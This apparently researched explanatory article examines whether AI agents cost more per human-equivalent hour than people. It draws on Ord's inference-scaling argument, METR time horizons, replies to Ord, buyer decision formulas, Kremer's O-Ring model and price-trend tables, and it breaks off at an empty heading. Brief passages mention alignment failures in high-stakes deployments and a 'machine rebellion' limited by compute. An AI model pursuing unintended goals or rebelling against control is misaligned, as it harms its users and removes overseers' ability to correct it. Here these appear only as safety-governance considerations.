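# Which tasks get automated first when AI agents cost more per hour than people

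## Background: when an agent that costs more than a worker is still worth paying for

An AI agent is a computer system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever passage a user supplies. Businesses buy agents to write software, review documents and answer customers, and they usually pay for the computing that each task uses. An agent is easy to justify when that bill is less than a person's pay for the same task. If the agent costs more than the person, a buyer would want it only where an hour of work is unusually valuable. Trading, computer security and legal work are the obvious candidates. The price of agents may therefore affect which kinds of work people hand over first.

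### Tokens, bills and human-equivalent hours

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) describes how the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far, the system draws one, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call running a finished model inference, and building it beforehand training. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared training to sending someone through school and university, and inference to the time that person then spends doing the job. A model that answers straight away uses few tokens. A model that drafts a report, criticises the draft and rewrites it may use ten or a hundred times as many, most of which the user never sees.

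Agents use even more computing. Those studied in *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) call tools, take in the results, revise their solutions, backtrack, pass parts of the work to subordinate agents and stop without a human signal. Inference cost is the price of all this computing for one task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists current prices of $8 per million tokens the model reads, $40 per million it writes and 20 cents per million it re-reads from a stored copy. Liu and colleagues let agents run for up to 100 million tokens at a stretch. At Anthropic's prices, a run of that length would cost $20 if it were all re-reading and $4,000 if it were all new writing, so the bill is hard to estimate from the token count alone.

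Agents and people work at different speeds, so comparing an agent's inference cost with a wage requires a common unit. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a skilled person does in one hour, however long the agent takes to do it. Suppose an agent uses $100 of tokens to finish a job in twenty minutes that would take an accountant four hours. The agent has done four human-equivalent hours of work at $25 each. If the accountant earns $50 an hour, the same job costs $200 by hand, and the cost ratio (inference cost divided by pay) is one half. When the ratio is above one, the agent costs more than the person.

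Skilled-human time is also used to measure ability. The evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's graphs show time horizons growing exponentially but leave out what the work costs. Ord tried to fill that gap in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*

### Why the first capable systems may be expensive

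Letting a model run longer usually improves its results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at the UK AI Security Institute by giving models far larger token budgets than test designers normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from one million tokens to ten million raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, going from 64,000 tokens to five million added 11.9 points. On a set of 71 computer security puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

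Longer runs barely improved results on other tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering tasks, an extra 14 million tokens raised the score by 0.3 points, and the gain on the medical test HealthBench was about as small. The averages hide wide differences between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems. Still, the spread between tests is large enough to take seriously. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that gains from longer runs depend on the task and on the method of searching for and verifying answers.

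Even where longer runs help, quality rises much more slowly than cost. Liu and colleagues rated solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten contests in eleven. They compared agents with a baseline that attempts the problem many times from scratch and keeps the best result. Making ten times as many attempts raises the baseline by exactly 400 points, whatever the problem. This is because the best result from eleven equal batches of attempts is equally likely to be in any batch, so ten batches together beat the other one ten times in eleven. The four agents in the study outpaced this baseline early in a session and fell behind it later. By then, gaining another 400 points required more than ten times as many total tokens. Few buyers would pay for that on a routine task, but some might if a slightly better answer were worth a great deal of money.

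In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), Ord explained what this means for prices. Until then, developers had made models more capable mainly by spending more on training, a cost they pay once and spread over all their users. By late 2024, press reports suggested that bigger training runs were bringing disappointing gains, while OpenAI's o1 model did better on hard mathematics the longer it reasoned. Ord's rule of thumb was that a tenfold increase in inference is worth roughly a fivefold increase in training (0.7 orders of magnitude). Both approaches can produce similar ability, but someone has to pay for the extra inference again on every task.

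On the training route, Ord expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human workers, so their owners could use them immediately and spend the profits on running more copies. On the inference route, each further tenfold increase in compute can raise the running cost by up to ten times, so there might be a period when human-level systems exist but cost more than the equivalent human labour. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said that a system that did human-level work for 10 cents an hour would have massive effects straight away, while one that cost $10,000 an hour might change very little at first.

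"Human-level" is an awkward term for machines that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, suggests asking, for each job, whether the first systems that can do it better than people cost more or less than its wages. This question is also better for predicting the order of automation, because the same system can be expensive compared with a clerk and cheap compared with a surgeon.

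Ord saw a reason for hope in the high price. If almost nobody can afford to use such systems widely, researchers could study their safety and world leaders could watch demonstrations before the systems transform society. Ord suggested that even $1 million an hour might be worth paying for a six-hour demonstration of superhuman intelligence at the United Nations General Assembly. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that at such prices the world would lack the computing power to run enough copies for a machine rebellion. Wiblin also said that if prices fell tenfold each year, a rate he thought a little too fast, researchers paying $10,000 an hour could study what people would be able to buy for $10 an hour three years later.

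That period lasts only while prices stay high, and prices have been falling. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, found that the cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic cut its token prices by a fifth between one version of Claude Fable and the next. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues against Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Ord had granted in the interview that costs would keep coming down, but expected them to stop falling at some point, possibly while the systems were still too expensive for almost all tasks. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because older abilities can become cheap while new ones arrive at a high price. In that case, the expensive period never quite ends but moves on to harder work.

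### From expensive systems to high-stakes work

In the interview, Ord imagined the price of an AI system dropping from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000, with new groups of users joining at each point. This implies a selection effect, in which users at any given price give agents only the tasks valuable enough to justify that price.

Economists had the core of this idea long before language models. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which a person or a computer can fill every job, and people have a productivity advantage, *a*, that varies from job to job. If an hour of human labour costs *w* and an hour of computer labour costs *r*, the computer is cheaper wherever *r* is less than *w*/*a*. When *r* is very high, only jobs with a very small *a* meet this condition, so machines first take the few jobs where they are strongest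 relative to people, then spread to others as *r* falls. But the model has one wage for all human labour and no separate charge for mistakes, so the order in which jobs pass to machines depends only on relative ability, not on what an hour is worth or how much damage an error does.

Developers sell their models in a way that shows a mild form of selection by price. Anthropic recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for ambitious technical work where judgement and accuracy matter most, and its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and office work. But this advice is about choosing between two models, and it would make sense even if both cost far less than a person.

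Concluding that expensive agents will be used for high-stakes work takes a further inference, which Ord does not make. Stakes are the loss from an error that nobody catches in time, and they can differ sharply from the wage and from the value of an hour's work. For example, a lorry driver on low pay can do enormous harm in a second, while a bad frame from a celebrated, expensive portrait photographer does none. A high price for agents favours tasks valuable enough to justify it. It favours high-stakes tasks only to the extent that high stakes go together with high pay, as they do in law, medicine and finance, or with some other gain.

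Where expensive agents are used matters a good deal for safety. If high prices confine them to a few laboratories, Ord's hope looks sound. If trading desks and law firms use them instead, early alignment failures, in which a model pursues something other than what its user or developer intended, could happen where they would do the most damage. But these could also be the places with the highest oversight intensity, where a person or another system reviews a large share of what the agent does. In the interview, Ord raised a related worry that AI companies or governments might run their models at extreme expense for their own most important work, outside the open market and out of public view.

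### The buyer's decision

A buyer who must choose between an agent and a person for one task can compare two sums. The agent is the better choice if

C + Ka + ea·L − B < W + Kh + eh·L

C is the inference cost of the task, and W is the pay of a person who does it. Ka and Kh are the costs of checking the agent's work and the person's work. L is the stakes, and ea and eh are the rates at which errors by the agent and by the person go uncaught. B is what the buyer gains because the agent finishes sooner or because many copies can work at once.

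Nobody seems to have published the rule in exactly this form. Zellinger and Thomson come closest. They assign dollar costs to running a language model, each second of delay, each mistake and each unanswered question, then pick the model with the lowest expected total. However, they compare models with each other, while the rule above compares an agent with a person. On difficult questions from a mathematics benchmark, the more expensive "reasoning" models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, if delay was free. With delay priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that running costs are likely to be small compared with the cost of errors, so buyers should normally use the most powerful model available. This is convincing for single questions that cost pennies, but C is no longer small for agent runs that cost hundreds or thousands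 of dollars.

Their worked estimate for medicine shows how to put a number on L, and how much that number depends on whose losses it counts. They take an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit over a real mistake, so an error costs about $333. This figure covers what the doctor's side pays out but omits most of the harm to patients. A buyer who decides on this basis will accept more risk than society would want, because L includes only the buyer's own losses.

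Errors that somebody catches raise C, because the buyer pays for another attempt. Erol and colleagues define the cost-of-pass as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. They compare it with the cost of hiring a human expert, whom they assume to be right nearly every time. At $300 an attempt and a 50% success rate, one correct answer costs $600 on average. This assumes that checking an answer is free. If each check costs $50, the average rises to $700, because the buyer pays for an average of two attempts and two checks.

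Rearranging the rule makes plain what a costly agent has to offer:

B + (Kh − Ka) + (eh − ea)·L > C − W

The right side is the agent's extra cost. Only speed or scale, cheaper checking, or a lower rate of uncaught errors can offset it.

High wages shrink that extra cost. An agent's cost depends on tokens, and a million tokens cost the same whether they go into a legal brief or a bug fix. If two jobs take the agent equally long, the one that pays people much more is more attractive to hand over. For the best-paid work, C may fall below W, and then the agent is worth considering on cost alone, even if it costs several times what most workers earn.

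Speed and scale favour the agent by raising B. Some customers clearly value speed, since Anthropic sells a fast mode at twice the normal price for up to 2.5 times the pace. Its value varies widely by task. Zellinger and Thomson suggest about $1 a minute for medical note-taking, whereas an online shop loses customers over delays of tenths of a second. But longer reasoning reduces the agent's speed advantage. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and notes that systems that rely on much more inference for their ability may be slower than people. Longer reasoning also limits scale, because with a hundred times the inference per task, the same hardware can serve only 1% as many tasks. The systems that most need a large B to justify their price may therefore have the smallest B.

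Stakes work differently from both, because L is multiplied by the difference between the agent's and the person's rates of uncaught errors. Each extra dollar of L strengthens the case for the agent if it lets fewer errors through than the person does, and weakens the case if it lets more through. Nobody can tell whether high stakes favor agents in a field without knowing both rates. An uncaught error counts the same in the buyer's calculation whether it comes from a lack of ability or from an alignment failure.

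### A ten-hour task

Suppose a task takes a skilled person ten hours and an agent can do it for $2,000, or $200 per human-equivalent hour. A software developer would do a task of that length for $1,000 and a litigator for $6,000. If checking costs the same in every case, B is zero, and errors cost nothing, the agent costs $1,000 more than the developer and $4,000 less than the litigator.

Now suppose that 5% of the agent's outputs contain an error nobody notices, against 2% of the litigator's, and that each such error loses the firm L dollars. The agent costs less overall when 2,000 + 0.05L is less than 6,000 + 0.02L, or when L is below about $133,000. The firm should therefore use the agent in a small contract dispute. In a case worth millions it should pay the litigator, because the agent's extra expected losses would far exceed the $4,000 it saves.

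If the error rates are reversed, to 2% for the agent and 5% for the person, higher stakes favour the agent. Its expected total cost is then lower than the litigator's at any level of L. The agent costs twice as much as the developer, so its expected total cost is higher on low-stakes code, but it becomes lower once L passes about $33,000. This is the clearest case of the selection argument, in which a buyer pays extra for the agent because mistakes are so expensive. The table gives the expected total cost of each option, in dollars, with both sets of error rates.

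| Stakes (L) | Agent, 5% errors | Litigator, 2% errors | Agent, 2% errors | Developer, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 33,333 | 3,667 | 6,667 | 2,667 | 2,667 |
| 100,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 133,333 | 8,667 | 8,667 | 4,667 | 7,667 |
| 500,000 | 27,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |

The same arithmetic gives the buyer's error tolerance, the highest error rate at which using the agent still pays. With equal checking costs and no gain from speed, it equals eh + (W − C)/L. Against a litigator who errs 2% of the time, the agent may err up to 6% of the time with $100,000 at stake, and up to 2.4% with $1 million at stake. Against an equally careful developer, who is cheaper than the agent, the limit is 1% at $100,000 and 1.9% at $1 million. As the stakes grow, both limits approach 2%, the person's own error rate, and the decision shifts from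 depending on price to depending almost entirely on whether the agent is more reliable than the person. More checking can lower the agent's uncaught error rate but adds cost, so the buyer also has to decide how much to review.

### Why unreliable workers end up on low-value work

A classic economic model gives a reason to expect that agents with high error rates will start in low-skill work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the space shuttle Challenger's O-rings, one kind of component among thousands, which malfunctioned in the cold and caused the shuttle to explode. The paper models production as a chain of *n* tasks in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. A worker's skill, *q*, is the average share of the product's full value that remains after the worker's task. For example, a *q* of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly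 and a 5% chance of making the product worthless. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' *q* values multiplied together.

Because the *q* values multiply, a reliable worker adds more value when the other workers are also reliable. In a firm with ten tasks whose first nine workers each have a *q* of 0.99, those nine preserve about 91% of the product's value, so hiring a tenth worker at 0.99 instead of 0.95 adds roughly 3.7% of full value. If the first nine each have a *q* of 0.80, they preserve only 13%, and the same upgrade adds about half a per cent. The firm with more reliable workers will therefore outbid the other for the better tenth worker. In equilibrium, reliable people work together, and small differences in reliability lead to large differences in pay.

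When tasks are done in sequence, their order matters as well. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands. A mistake at a late stage destroys the work of all the earlier stages, so more reliable workers end up at the later stages, where the good is worth more. Kremer proves this by showing that if a less reliable worker held a later stage than a more reliable one, swapping them would raise their total income by the difference in price times the difference in skill. Reliable workers also end up making more complicated products, such as aircraft rather than textiles, because more tasks mean more ways to fail.

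Kremer wrote about people, but his mathematics also applies to agents. It implies that an agent with a lower *q* than the available staff should work on early drafts, simple products and cheap inputs, which is nearly the opposite of what the selection argument predicts. In Kremer's model, pay also depends on reliability, so an unreliable worker can find a job by accepting a low wage. An agent's price depends on the number of tokens it uses, so an agent can be both expensive and unreliable, while a human worker who was both would get no job offers.

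One of Kremer's assumptions fits agents badly, however. He assumes that quantity cannot substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. With agents, quantity can sometimes replace quality, provided a person or a program can tell good results from bad. Blind repetition works this way in the study by Liu and colleagues, where an automatic scorer picks the best attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, success rates rose by 25.2 points if the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points if they did not. On HealthBench, some models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A buyer with a cheap and dependable test can get reliable results from an unreliable agent by paying for more attempts, even on valuable work. Without such a test, Kremer's assumption still applies, and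 the buyer may give the agent only the less valuable parts of the work.

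## Whether agents do cost more per hour than people

The worked example above assumed an agent that costs $200 per human-equivalent hour. Researchers disagree about whether real agents cost close to that much. Most of the argument concerns METR's records of how AI models perform on software tasks, and cost estimates based on them differ by a factor of ten or more.

METR's suite has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for most tasks, METR pays skilled contractors to do the work and uses the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. METR then fits a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths and reads the time horizon off it. The time horizon measures difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than the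 contractor did.

Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) published a warning from a main author of its original study that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

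A model could reach a long horizon cheaply, or only by using an enormous amount of computing. Ord pointed out that over seven years the models had grown 4,000-fold in size, while the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of this growth. If horizons triple each year and the cost of reaching them also triples, the ratio of agent cost to human cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become steadily less competitive with people, and METR's trend, like Formula 1, ends up "showing what is possible, but not what is practical".

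### Ord's reading of METR's chart

Ord first asked METR what its test runs had cost. The totals were a poor guide, because METR keeps a model running until its results stop improving, and sometimes long after. Ord then used a chart METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent, with a similar curve for human engineers. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

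If a model reaches a horizon of T hours at a cost of C dollars, its hourly cost is r = C/T. Taking logarithms gives log T = log C − log r. All points with the same hourly cost therefore lie on a straight line with a slope of one, and cheaper lines lie further to the left. For each model, Ord found the cheapest such line that still touched the curve, and called the point of contact the model's sweet spot. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon. Beyond it, doubling the spending buys less than twice the horizon. (Ord describes the sweet spot as the place where diminishing marginal returns set in. Strictly, the return on each extra dollar starts to fall a little earlier, and at the sweet spot it has come down to the average return.)

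Ord also marked a saturation point on each curve, where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At that point, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord concedes that one tenth is arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer than the sweet spot to METR's headline figures, because METR tries to find the best a model can do at any price.

At their sweet spots, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 at best for a human engineer. Hourly costs were higher further along the curves. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the start of its plateau, over thirty times its best rate. The table shows Ord's figures for two OpenAI models and the cost of a whole task calculated from them.

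| Worker | Task length | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | 1.5 hours | $120 | $180 |

On these figures, a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much with GPT-5, and o3 at saturation costs nearly three times as much as the engineer and fails half the time. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

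Ord acknowledged that much of this was provisional. The chart covered few models, and he had not calculated trend lines or plotted hourly cost against release date. Some models gave no answer until the last possible moment, which put misleading upticks at the ends of their curves. The most serious problem was that METR seemed to have estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so their actual costs might be several times lower. These were the two models that had appeared to cost as much as people or more. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, showed a similar link between horizon and token use, but with a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest.

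### Bigger tasks or more spending per task

The cost per task can rise because a model does longer tasks or because it spends more for each hour of human work (Greenblatt, 2026, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*). If one model does one-hour tasks for $2 and its successor does ten-hour tasks for $20, the cost per task has gone up tenfold but the hourly cost is unchanged. If the successor instead needs $100 for the ten-hour task, some of its gain in ability came from spending more per hour. Developers can repeat the first kind of gain without making their models too expensive to sell. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of that kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This was a judgement, and the graphs that illustrated it used invented data.

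In the discussion below the post, Ord observed that the early parts of METR's curves are even better than Greenblatt supposed, since the horizon there sometimes grows as roughly the fifth power of spending. Some of that steepness, and any flattening at longer horizons, may partly reflect how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to thirty, whereas going from thirty minutes to five hours is much harder.

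Greenblatt's other, more damaging objection was that METR's curves show what happens if somebody cuts an agent off early, not what the same agent could achieve if told from the start to work within a small budget. An agent that writes up its answer in the last few minutes scores nothing at any lower budget, even if it could have written something adequate much sooner. Ord accepted the point. The chart therefore probably understates how well agents do on small budgets, and so overstates their hourly cost.

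### What the individual runs cost

A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. A 2026 reply to Ord on the web forum LessWrong comes close to this test. Its author, who credits Greenblatt with its ideas, took METR's records of individual runs, multiplied the tokens in each run by the model's listed price, and divided the result by the human cost of the same task.

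The author compared the cost of inference with the cost of human labor on tasks that each model had completed and that were about as long as its time horizon (roughly 0.8 to 1.3 times as long). For the frontier models of early 2026, inference cost around 3% of what a person would have cost. If the person earns $120 an hour, that is $3.60 for work that would take them an hour. This ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours over successive models. It was also no higher for longer completed tasks than for shorter ones, although the author warns that models probably succeed only on long tasks that happen to be cheap.

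The author then estimated how fast progress would have been under a spending limit. One fitted curve gave the chance that a model completes a task of a given length, and another gave the chance that a completed run stays under the limit. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a success within the limit, and the affordable horizon is the longest task length at which this chance is at least one half. The author tried limits from a quarter of human cost down to one thirty-second, which is $3.75 for a one-hour task that costs $120 when a person does it. Tight limits ruled out some models, but under every limit the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months after 2024, about as fast as with no limit.

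The gap between these results and Ord's comes largely from the difference between a spending limit and actual spending. The cost axis on METR's chart shows the most an agent may spend on any one task, and on most tasks it spends far less. The time horizon at each limit comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so the horizon rises when a higher limit lets the model finish a few very long tasks. In the reply's analysis, GPT-5's horizon rises from about two hours towards three and a half once the limit passes $10, mostly because of successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours. Ord's method divides the large budget needed for those long tasks by the much shorter horizon, so a limit set by a four-hour task is divided by an hour and a half.

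GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needs a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, the method's hourly costs were 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs. An error that varies this much between models could create a false trend or hide a real one.

On this point the reply is convincing. Even the very long tasks that push up the limit are cheap by human standards. Four hours of an engineer's time costs $480 at Ord's rate, and an agent that spent $50 on the job would cost about a tenth of that. Ord's argument about the shape of the curves still stands. Past a certain point, each extra bit of ability costs more than the last, and a buyer who insists on the best a model can do may pay many times the typical price.

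### What happens when failures count

The figure of 3% covers only successful runs. Buyers also pay for failed runs, which make up half of all runs at a model's time horizon. When the author included failed attempts, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, and hardly changed for most other models. The ratio also stays below one at the shorter task lengths where models succeed 80% of the time. But a buyer's total bill depends on the mean, which a few very expensive runs can raise well above the median.

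If an agent succeeds half the time, a buyer who retries until it succeeds pays, on average, for one failed run per success. If a successful run costs 3% of a person's pay for the same work, a failed run would have to cost 97% of that pay, about 32 times as much as a successful one, for the agent to be as expensive as the person.

That calculation assumes that a retry always has a fair chance of success, which isn't true in METR's data. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, had mixed results on another third, and failed every time on the rest, where retrying is useless. More realistically, a buyer might let the agent try once and give the failed tasks to a person. If the agent succeeds half the time and each attempt costs 3% of human pay, the average cost per task is 53% of human pay. If failed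 attempts cost 30% instead, the average is 66.5%. In both cases, most of the cost is the person's pay for doing the failed tasks rather than the price of tokens, and the buyer still saves money if recognising failures costs less than the amount saved.

The inputs to the 3% figure are also rough and err in both directions. METR's records give only total tokens, so the author assumed an even split between tokens read and tokens written. Agents mostly re-read their own history, which is much cheaper, so the assumption probably makes them look too expensive. The list prices came from a reseller, OpenRouter, which in at least one case charged twice what the developer did.

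METR's human times, however, come from contractors who were new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks that its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need. An employee who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task in thirty minutes, which would raise the ratio of agent cost to human cost from 3% to 12%. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap like this would not raise the price of tokens, but it would mean that agents start failing at much shorter tasks in real offices than in METR's tests.

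### Why some companies spend more on AI than on staff

In the spring of 2026, several executives seemed to confirm that agents cost more than people. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*, Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's head of applied deep learning, said that his team's computing cost far more than its employees. Uber's technology chief had already used up the company's entire 2026 AI budget. Amos Bar-Joseph, who runs the start-up Swan AI, boasted online about the size of his Anthropic bill.

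All three were talking about total spending, not the price of a given piece of work. Suppose a team of ten engineers costs $2 million a year and spends $4 million on agents. The headline would be the same however much work the agents did. If they did the work of another hundred engineers, who would have cost $20 million, their cost ratio would be 0.2. If they did the work of five engineers, it would be 4.

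Catanzaro's example is especially hard to interpret, because a deep learning team may need computing to train models and run experiments, which extra employees could not do by hand. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said "The budget I thought I would need is blown away already" because of a shift to AI coding tools (Rogelberg, 2026, *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees*). Heavier use than planned would explain his mistaken forecast at any price per task. Bar-Joseph presented his bill as a substitute for hiring, which makes sense only if he thinks the agents are cheaper than the staff he would otherwise need.

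Rogelberg supports Catanzaro's remark with a 2024 MIT study, in which automation made economic sense for only 23% of roles where vision is a main part of the work. But that study looked at visual tasks and came out before the agents these companies were paying for.

Some of the money spent on agents can go to reasoning that the task doesn't need. Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different settings in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For example, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models fixed a group of software problems for an average of 27 cents each at low effort and $1.24 at the highest effort tested. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. Without it, another GPT-5.6 model made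 four times as many calls and cost 4.6 times as much. Users see only whether the task succeeded, so they cannot tell whether a lower setting would have been enough. Starting at the lowest setting and moving to the highest only after a failed check did at least as well as always using the highest and usually cost less, but this works only where a dependable check exists.

### Comparisons on the same work

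Comparisons of people and agents on identical tasks are consistent with the reply to Ord. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) puts the average cost per task at $24.79 for people, against $0.94 and $2.39 for two agents, or about 4% and 10% of the human cost. The agents' work was worse, however, so a customer who needs human-quality work would have to add the cost of correcting it.

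The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by giving agents real freelance projects and counting only results that are at least as good as a professional's. One of its measures, autoflation, is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if the buyer chooses the cheapest acceptable option for each one, whether person or agent. If all the projects cost the same and agents were practically free, autoflation would equal the share of projects that agents do well enough, and a further tenfold price cut would add almost nothing. The best agent did 2.5% of the projects well enough in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If agents were cheap throughout that period, nearly all of the extra saving came from better work.

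Waiting for an agent can cost more than the tokens it uses. To price the wait, Sun and colleagues multiplied the time a model spends generating text by the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. On the agent tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, waiting made up about 58–98% of the combined cost. Including roughly six minutes of a person's time raised the cost of the $1.24 software fix to $4.62. The same six minutes would cost $60 for a litigator paid $600 an hour.

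This assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. Most of them work at Together AI, which sells inference, so a method that makes inference look like the small part of the bill suits their employer. Even so, the calculation shows that a cheap agent can become expensive if a highly paid person has to supervise it step by step. That person's time then makes up most of the cost, and they may not be able to use the hours the agent was meant to save for anything else.

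### How long an expensive period could last

At current prices, agents can cost far less per hour than people. An engineer paid $120 an hour costs $3,240 for 27 hours of work. For the same money, at Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, an agent could write 81 million new tokens or re-read 16 billion stored ones. A run of 100 million tokens would cost about $91 if 95% were re-read, 4% were read for the first time and 1% were newly written. If that run completed a task that takes the engineer 27 hours, the agent would cost around $3.40 per hour of the engineer's time. About 80% of the 100 million tokens would have to be newly written for the agent to cost as much as the engineer.

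So agents seem never to have cost more per hour than people on software tasks they can do reliably, except perhaps for a few early reasoning models. They more plausibly cost more on tasks at the limit of their abilities, where success takes very long runs or many attempts. METR has begun to measure that limit with an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget above which a person works more cheaply than an agent.

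How long an agent remains more expensive than a person at a task depends on how far above human cost it starts and how fast its price falls. Erol and colleagues found that the price of answering hard quantitative questions halved every few months, which is roughly a tenfold fall each year. Rogelberg cites a much slower forecast from the research firm Gartner, that inference for a model with a trillion parameters will become over 90% cheaper in four years. Gartner's figure is for a model of fixed size, but smaller models tend to catch up with the abilities of larger ones, so the price of a fixed level of ability should fall faster. Using the two rates as rough bounds, the table shows how long a task would take to fall to the cost of a person if wages stay the same.

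| Starting cost ratio | Costs fall tenfold each year | Costs fall tenfold every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 1 year 11 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 8 years |

Even if Ord's figure for o3 were right, and it cost about three times as much as a person, it would have stayed more expensive for between six months and two years. Tasks that start at a hundred times the human cost could stay expensive for much longer, but few buyers would use agents for them in the meantime.

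Prices could also stop falling or go up. Axios reported that Anthropic had changed its pricing because of a surge in demand, and Rogelberg cites an estimate that fees for AI software rose by 20% to 37% in a year. Keith Lee, a finance professor, told Rogelberg that flat subscriptions may not cover the cost of serving heavy users. A shortage of computing power would lengthen every period in the table.

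Agents are most likely to cost more per hour than people, at least for a time, on tasks where more computing keeps improving the result, such as the hard mathematics and security puzzles that the UK AI Security Institute tested. This mostly doesn't apply to routine software work, because longer runs add little and short ones are cheap. Agents are also more likely to cost more than people in poorly paid work than in well-paid work. At $3.60 per human-equivalent hour, an agent costs 3% as much as an engineer paid $120 an hour and 24% as much as somebody paid $15, excluding the cost of checking and mistakes.

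## Software and research work inside AI companies

The companies that build AI models use agents heavily in their own work, and in theory they are close to ideal buyers. Their staff are expensive. METR treats $300,000 a year, or $150 an hour, as a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. Much of the work is code, which a program can often test within minutes. The companies also control the computers that run their agents, so they pay the cost of running a model rather than the public price.

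The cost of running an internal agent can understate its true expense. A chip running the agent cannot also serve a paying customer or train the next model, so when computing is scarce, the true cost is whatever the company gives up by using its chips this way. A developer can also use a model before selling it, at a cost no customer would accept. Ord's worry about companies running models at extreme expense for their own most important work therefore applies first to software and research work inside AI companies.

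### The expenditure horizon

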